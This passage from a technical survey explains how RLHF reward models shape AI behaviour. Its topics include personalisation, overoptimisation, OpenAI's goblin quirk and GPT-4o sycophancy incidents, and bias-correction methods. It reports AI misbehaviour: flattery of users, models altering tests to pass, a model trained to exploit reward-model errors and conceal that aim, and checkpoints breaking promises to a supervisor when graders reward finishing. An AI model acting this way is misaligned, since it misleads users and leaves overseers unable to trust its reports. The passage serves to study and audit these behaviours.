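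People are less consistent than simulated users. In a later experiment, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations with AI models. They ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of cases.

### Bringing back the PRISM participants

That experiment provides some of the best evidence on whether real people benefit. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, almost two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

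- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the same model after further training that also learned a short code for each participant from their own ratings
- a Llama model whose prompt included the participant's demographic details, in some cases with a written summary of their preferences

Further training changed the policies directly, without a reward model, so the experiment tests the value of individual preference data but not of personalised scores.

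Participants rated the model trained on pooled data 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model on a 100-point scale, and the personalised one 5.8 points higher. Pooled data thus provided about three quarters of the personalised model's improvement, and individual data provided the remaining 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after their conversations, the difference between the personalised and pooled models was no longer statistically significant. They said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model than for the ordinary one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

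Changing tastes probably don't explain the small difference, since 92% of participants said the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share more preferences than their disagreements imply. They also point out that pooled training can adapt to individuals indirectly, because people with different tastes often ask different questions. Another likely reason is the lack of data per person, which probably also explains why Chen, Zheng and Zhu found only a tiny gain from personal information in the same dataset.

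Participants rated the model with the personal prompt 3.6 points below the ordinary one. Much of this gap came from its shorter answers. The researchers used small models and did not refine the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about personalisation in leading commercial assistants, but it fits other evidence that demographic details predict one person's taste poorly.

Further training also made the models more flattering. An AI grader scored the conversations on 10-point scales, and the two further-trained models together scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants preferred responses with more of either trait. A response that scored one point higher for sycophancy received 2.3 more rating points, after accounting for length and other traits. The researchers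 did not report separate figures for the personalised and pooled models, so the increases can't be attributed to personalisation and may come from training on people's ratings in general.

The study also raises doubts about the simulated users in much other research on personalisation. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it play that person. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models when it held its own conversations. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time (chance is 25%), and it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one overall. Simulated users may therefore be unreliable for measuring a difference as small as the one between these two models.

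### When personalised models lose to pooled ones

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several published personalisation methods with a standard pooled reward model. It tested them on the choices of people who were new to the pooled model, and the personalised models could first adapt to some of each new person's choices.

| Data | Choices per new person | Pooled model's accuracy | Personalised models' accuracy |
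|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 100 | 73.7% | 65.3% to 87.0% |
| PRISM conversations | about 15 | 64.5% | 49.1% to 62.7% |
| Titles of research papers | about 49 | 85.0% | 43.6% to 85.0% |

Personalisation worked best on the summaries, where people differed in simple matters of style and each had made many choices. On PRISM, every personalised model did worse than the pooled one. Weights fitted to a handful of choices can reflect chance rather than taste, and the resulting errors may outweigh the benefit of personalising. Rezk and colleagues also criticise earlier papers for not comparing their models with pooled ones, and report that some published code did not reproduce the original results.

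For the third dataset, the researchers assumed that each author preferred their paper's real title to the title of a different paper on a similar subject. A reward model could often pick the real title by matching it to the paper's summary, without any information about the author's style. This may be why the pooled model did so well, and it makes the dataset a weak test of personal taste.

The researchers also used the dataset to test whether a better reward model led to better writing. They had language models write titles while a reward model influenced the choice of each word, then measured how many words the results shared with the author's own title. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the pooled reward model and a personalised one that was 19 percentage points less accurate both produced an overlap score of 46.0, compared with 45.5 without a reward model. The score rose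 to 48.9 when the researchers instead showed the language model examples of the author's earlier choices that were relevant to the new paper. Developers with a capable language model may therefore find it cheaper to adapt to a user this way than to train a personalised reward model. Shared words are a rough measure, though, since an author might like a title they would not have written.

### The costs of following individual tastes

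Personalisation can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. It became better at predicting those choices, but its accuracy on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The large losses occurred with simulated users, and accuracy hardly changed with the human choices between summaries. Some of the damage may have come from training on narrow data rather than from learning personal tastes, since reward models trained on one dataset often lose accuracy elsewhere.

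A more basic objection is that some tastes are bad for the people who have them. Suppose 30% of users choose a flattering response over an honest one 80% of the time, while the rest do so 40% of the time.

| Reward model | Flattering response wins | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 52% | +0.08 |
| Personalised, users who like flattery | 80% | +1.39 |
| Personalised, other users | 40% | −0.41 |

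The pooled model slightly favours flattery for everyone. Personalisation removes this bias for the 70% who prefer honesty, but makes it much stronger for the other 30%, who may be the people most easily misled. If the feature were ornate language, the same numbers would be a good argument for personalisation, because each group would get what it likes and nobody would be worse off.

The case for personalisation is therefore strongest where a preference is only a matter of taste. A pooled model applies the majority's taste in poetry to people who don't share it, for no benefit. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also makes this argument for minority views, but warns that personalised models could flatter users and create echo chambers. It suggests collecting data in a way that separates real disagreement from the denial of facts. The policy also limits the harm if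 the reward model only selects among responses the policy has already generated, because a user who likes falsehoods can get one only if it is among those responses.

A developer could also let only some weights vary between people, keeping those for accuracy and safety the same for everyone. This is difficult with learned features, because they have no names and one feature may combine several qualities. A feature that tracks warmth, for example, may also track agreement with the user, so a person who asked for a friendlier assistant could get one that corrects them less often.

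## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the learned taste

A reward model's preferences reach users through the policy, but how often the policy uses a feature is not proportional to how strongly the reward model prefers it. If raters choose responses with a certain feature 62% of the time, a policy trained on their choices may use the feature in 2% of its responses or in nearly all of them. The rate depends on how often the policy used the feature before training and how strongly the developer optimized it for high scores.

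### How a small bonus becomes a habit

Developers usually train the policy to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its original one, taken over responses the trained policy writes. The number β sets how much the score counts relative to the KL penalty, so a large β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation.

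For any one prompt, an exact formula gives the policy that does best under this rule:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × e^(β × score) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a policy uses sea imagery in 1% of its responses. The reward model has learned to add 0.5 points for it, and responses with and without it are otherwise equal.

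| β | Odds of sea imagery multiplied by | Responses with sea imagery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 10 | 148 | 60% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With a bonus of 0.5 for a feature, a rater prefers the response that has it only 62% of the time, which is odds of 1.65 to 1. Each unit of β multiplies the policy's odds of using the feature by 1.65, so the effect compounds. But the policy has to use the feature to begin with. One that used sea imagery once in a million responses would use it only about 148 times in a million at β = 10.

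Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a feature can spread because it often occurs alongside something else that scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β × score) among the starting policy's responses. The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so a few very high ones can matter more than the average.

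Suppose a user states a falsehood and the starting policy agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and scores 2, so agreement averages 0.2. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to 38%. At β = 4, it raises agreement to 85%. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce agreement, but it does so only when the training is weak.

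Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a policy write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. Those averages came from a different language model's responses, so the reward model's preference was not limited to one model's writing.

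If each of 100 otherwise equal responses has a 1% chance of containing sea imagery, and a developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, that response will contain sea imagery 63% of the time. This is true however small a bonus the reward model gives sea imagery.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Optimisation can also raise the score while making responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this early on at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

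The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best of n responses: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, choosing the best of n improves quality until d reaches 2.5, and by d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

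Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not raise the score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

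Random error in the scores cannot by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both vary by the same amount. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, half a point of real improvement. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the errors reward models make on responses unlike any that raters compared.

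An arbitrary taste would not show up as a fall in the gold score in this experiment, because the gold model had learned from OpenAI's raters. If they liked a certain kind of metaphor, a policy that overused it would get higher gold scores too. Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model departs from its source of labels, which is a separate problem from a taste that the source itself holds.

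Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which developers repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh human feedback. This slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

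The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the greatest improvement a policy can achieve. It grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. More data helps very slowly. The researchers tested between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √log M grows by only 40%.

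Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest model log M fitted about as well. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences, or with policies whose weights they trained.

Generative reward models write out text before scoring. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that those that reasoned before giving a verdict predicted a gold model's preferences better than those that gave only the verdict, but usually produced worse policies when used for training. Larger reward models produced better policies, even when they were bigger than the policy itself, but partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones.

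### The goblins

A taste that no developer intended spread through several generations of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1, whose metaphors increasingly featured goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After its launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but it investigated again when mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

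ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option was called Nerdy. Its instructions were to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who acknowledged that the world is strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions could account for some of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in the training. It compared responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same problem. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature responses higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. The policy would have learned to write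 about goblins whether the reward favored the words or the playfulness. OpenAI does not report how large the bonus was, but a small one can be enough, as the sea-imagery example shows.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses generated without those instructions. Training adjusts the same network that produces responses in every setting, so a habit learned in one setting may spread to others.

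References to creatures also re-entered training through the model's own responses. Developers often reuse these as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin" among the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

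The policy formula shows that if a new model starts with the old one's habits, the KL penalty keeps it close to them. As long as the bonus remains, two rounds of training at β = 4 have the same effect as one round at β = 8. Sea imagery would go from 1% of responses to 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three, although the change in each round would look moderate relative to where that round started.

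OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress creature words in Codex, its coding assistant.

The report names a reward signal but doesn't explain whether it came from a reward model trained on people's choices, an AI judge or something else. Raters may have liked the goblins, or the goblins may have been rewarded only because they appeared in playful writing. The case is good evidence of how far training can spread a rewarded quirk, but it doesn't show how the quirk came to be rewarded.

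### Flattery in GPT-4o

Human feedback played a clearer part in an earlier episode. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

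The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

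A developer who adds several rewards together can reverse the policy's behaviour without changing any of them. For example, if the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and user feedback adds 0.8, flattery earns a net reward of 0.3 points.

| Weight on user feedback | Combined effect of flattery on the score | Flattering responses after training at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.37 | 0.3% |
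| 50% | +0.15 | 33% |

Both policies in the table start with flattery in 10% of their responses. The effect of flattery on the score changes sign when user feedback reaches about 38% of the total weight, and strong optimisation makes the change abrupt.

Thumbs data also differ from the ratings of hired raters because the person who asked the question also judges the response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it, whereas a separate rater may not hold the belief. They did not test this, but it would fit the votes on Arena, where users favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid.

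The buttons also capture only an immediate reaction. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls their business plan brilliant and regret it a month later, but the rating stays in the data.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

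OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's contribution is unknown. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

### When the policy learns what a reward model favours

A policy can learn to satisfy a reward model's tastes without representing anything about how it is scored. Responses with goblins scored well, so training made them more likely. But language models also learn from text about AI, including how developers train it. A capable policy could learn what reward models tend to favour and adapt its responses to match, even if training never rewarded those particular behaviours.

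Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built such a model at Anthropic. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, code that names variables in an unconventional style, and medical advice that does not suggest seeing a doctor. They generated news stories, company memos, research abstracts and other documents that presented these errors as real, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

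They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They first trained it to imitate example responses that did so, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had the 47 flaws. They removed any example where one of the other five errors could have applied. One of those five was a supposed liking for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

After this training, the model exploited the five held-out errors far more often than before. It had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The documents described both self-referential poems and chocolate in recipes as ways to get a high score, and the two had nothing else in common. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), mentions chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model defended by claiming that it added depth of flavour.

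A second test used errors that the model had never encountered. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to text formatted as computer code. When they then asked about another article, on solar panels, the model often put its answer in a code block. To check whether the model would follow any reported taste, they also tried articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the model learned to exploit the 47 errors, it responded to both kinds of article about equally. Afterwards, it followed the supposed tastes of reward models more often.

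Versions trained without the invented documents showed this behaviour much less. The model therefore needed both information about what reward models favour and practice in acting on it.

The set-up was highly artificial. The errors were fictional, the documents described them explicitly, and the researchers demonstrated the behaviour before reinforcing it. A real policy would have to work out a reward model's tastes from scattered hints or from its own experience of training. The experiment shows that a policy can come to pursue high scores in general, but not how often ordinary training has this result.

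Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes. All three found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the general text they had received. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

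Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a method that learns directly from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. This model also exploited errors held out of training. A version that only imitated high-scoring responses did not, which suggests that contrasting good scores with bad ones matters for generalisation. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, but the replication is no more realistic than the original because it reuses the invented documents.

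### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for similar behaviour in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to show it. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic check or a system that monitors the model in use. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do what the developer wants.

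To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because models sometimes recognised the test and chose whatever they expected the testers to approve of. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of the model on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had done. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

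gap = share of double quotes in the first copy − share of double quotes in the second

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's opposing one. Without that opposing preference, the result would be ambiguous, since a model that learned only that graders like double quotes might infer that users like them too.

The researchers used three such choices of coding style, all arbitrary tastes. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three out of four tests.

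They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed only at improving capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against the law. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader's preferences in particular, rather than to instructions from authorities in general.

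The same pattern appeared when honesty was involved. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the work only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

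In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise in most cases before it read any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task left its behaviour almost unchanged. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect, making the model keep its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

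Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. A model can do this from narrow habit, but these two had also become more responsive to graders' tastes in matters unrelated to the cheating. In a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original version of one model to 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

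The measure has several weaknesses. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively to make it work, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the training had failed. Some models recalled the documents when asked directly but did not apply them in complex tasks. Training on the documents might also change a model in ways unrelated to its view of the grader. More capable models may eventually recognise that someone has planted the information. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming exercises. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

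The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on human choices. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting, and suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might seek reward mainly in conversation. They have not tested this, but if they are right, such a model could pick up a new taste of its raters by reading about it, before any reward model had scored a response that catered to that taste.

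## Finding and removing unwanted preferences

Developers can correct a reward model's preferences by changing the data it learns from, the weight each preference pair gets in training, or the finished network. They usually start with the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that raters chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. An obvious remedy is to discard pairs until the longer response wins in only half of those that remain.

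### Balancing the data

Balancing the data can create a bias where there was none. In the earlier example, raters care only about completeness, and the longer response wins 69% of comparisons because it is the more complete one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that can detect completeness gives length itself no weight. A developer who notices the 69% might balance the data by randomly discarding pairs that the longer response won until it wins 50%.

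| More complete response | Wins before balancing | Wins after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 82% | 67% |
| The shorter one | 82% | 91% |

The same reward model would now learn to subtract 0.81 points from the longer response. To avoid this, the developer would have to balance length among pairs of equally complete responses, which would require a way to measure completeness.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

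Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons that were missing from the data. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to include it. They kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They mixed these new pairs with ordinary ones from Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then trained existing reward models further on the mixture.

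On edited test pairs, the extra training cut the reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the change varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Every new pair puts the feature in the losing response, so training lowers the feature's weight whether or not the model had overvalued it. The original models already gave lists about as much weight as people did, and flattery slightly less, so lowering these weights moved the models further from people's choices. Developers should therefore compare the reward model with people on each feature before using this method. The method also requires a way to detect each feature and a language model that can add it without changing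 much else. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies against the corrected models.

### Relabelling choices

Sometimes the data already contain the right comparison, but raters chose the response the developer considers worse. The developer can then swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Movva and colleagues did this with Arena users' votes against refusals. They ranked the pairs by how strongly each one showed this feature, swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data.

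Correcting the reward model raised its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe responses quite consistently. The corrected model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change.

Relabelling is easy once someone has identified the feature, but the edited data no longer record what people chose. Arena also uses its votes to rank language models, and the same correction changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

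### Reweighting the pairs

Wang and colleagues used patterning, which keeps the existing pairs and gives each one its own weight in training. The developer specifies the unwanted feature with a benchmark on which it sometimes helps and sometimes misleads, instead of describing it.

The researchers used RM-Bench, which has responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. On Easy items the correct response is more elaborate in style, on Normal items the styles match, and on Hard items the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of item. The researchers' own model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 87.6% on Easy items and 42.4% on Hard ones.

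To find out which training pairs were responsible, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model, all of which still fitted the training data well. If the copies that fit a particular pair unusually well also do better on Hard items, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard items. The researchers measured this with the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on Hard items, loss on the pair − average training loss)

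Cov is the covariance across the copies, which is positive when the two quantities rise and fall together. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on Hard items. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs and all three kinds of item. They then solved for the smallest change in the weights that should raise the loss on Easy items and lower it on the others. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and the researchers swapped the labels on these. Finally, they retrained the reward model with the new weights.

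| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Target set by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Target set by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Some loss of accuracy on Easy items is a sign of success, because the original model got many of them right on style alone. On everyday chat, the first target brought accuracy on Easy and Hard items to almost the same level, about 66%, but on computer code it changed almost nothing.

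The method performed badly on harmless requests that a model should answer. Accuracy on the Easy items of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while accuracy on the Hard ones rose to 89.1%, so the model now favoured plainer responses. The researchers traced much of this to a small set of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The longer response may well have won because it answered the question, but the method counted these pairs as evidence of a preference for length. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could find the cause and test it by experiment.

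The gain on Hard items probably overstates the general improvement, since the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to test the result. They also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't fully independent either. But patterning did more than penalise length. Weights based on length alone overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on Hard items than on Easy ones, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than patterning did. The patterning weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and partly for a Llama model.

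### Editing the hidden state

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still change the hidden state from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues start with pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" and the same answer with a hedge. They subtract the average hidden state of the responses without the feature from the average of those with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, and they remove it from every hidden state h with the formula

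new h = h − α(p · h)p

where α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing in that direction remains.

The choice of examples used to find p can change the score a lot. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the score is half the first plus the second. A long, correct answer at (3, 1) scores 2.5. If the examples differed only in length, p is (1, 0), and removing it leaves a hidden state of (0, 1), which scores 1. But if the long examples were also more often correct, p might be (0.6, 0.8). The new hidden state is then (1.44, −1.08), which scores −0.36, lower than the 0 for a short, incorrect answer at (0, 0).

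The method reduced biases about length and hedging in the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Some models also preferred answers at a certain position in a list of options, and the method weakened this preference in three of them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and stayed the same after correcting for hedging. It fell to 69.3% after correcting for length, for position, or for all three biases at once.

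The best edit strength (α) differs between models. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favoured statements of high confidence mainly when the answer was right. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 without any edit to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 without any edit to 0.13 at α = 1.

The preference for agreeing with the user was hard to correct because the reward model represented deserved and undeserved agreement along the same direction. Fein and colleagues also consider the preference for particular language models' styles hard to correct, because it seems to have several sources that vary with the prompt.

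### Correcting too far

Any of these methods can replace a bias with its opposite. Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 points for a correct answer and adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. The table shows the effect of subtracting a length penalty from the scores of a correct 477-word solution and an incorrect 184-word one, the average lengths in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test.

| Penalty per 100 words | Lead of the long correct solution | Predicted chance that it wins |
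|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.09 | 89% |
| 0.2 | +1.50 | 82% |
| 0.5 | +0.62 | 65% |
| 0.8 | −0.26 | 44% |

A penalty of 0.2 cancels the bias exactly. A penalty of 0.8 makes the short wrong answer score higher. In that test, several recent reward models already behaved somewhat like the last row, and the edit to their hidden states reduced this opposite bias toward short answers too.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, and a weaker one will then help. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete, in which case any correction does harm. They suggest trying a range of strengths and measuring the quality of the resulting policy at each.

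### When correcting one feature strengthens another

A correction can also fix the bias it targets but make something else worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A policy trained with a length penalty has to shorten its responses, and one easy way is to drop hedges. If the reward model also scores confident answers higher, dropping hedges both reduces the penalty and raises the score.

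Substitution requires spurious features that are correlated with one another. It escapes notice when the developer tests the correction on a fixed set of responses and not on those the policy writes after training. The simplest case in the paper is a score that is a weighted sum of features, each of which follows a bell curve among the starting policy's responses. With β as the strength of optimisation, training moves the average of feature j by

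β × (w₁Cov(j, 1) + w₂Cov(j, 2) + …)

where each w is a feature's weight in the score and each Cov is a covariance among the starting policy's responses. If a developer removes a weight of 1 on length and β is 1, the average of every other feature therefore changes by minus its covariance with length.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
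|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction can be identical in all four rows, and only the starting policy need differ. A test on a fixed set of responses would then give the same result for all four. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no such test can reliably tell the outcomes apart, even if it uses the true quality of every response. They also prove that a developer can tell them apart by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both quality and the other spurious features. The first theorem shows that substitution can go undetected, but not how often it happens.

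To see whether this happens in practice, researchers trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open-ended questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
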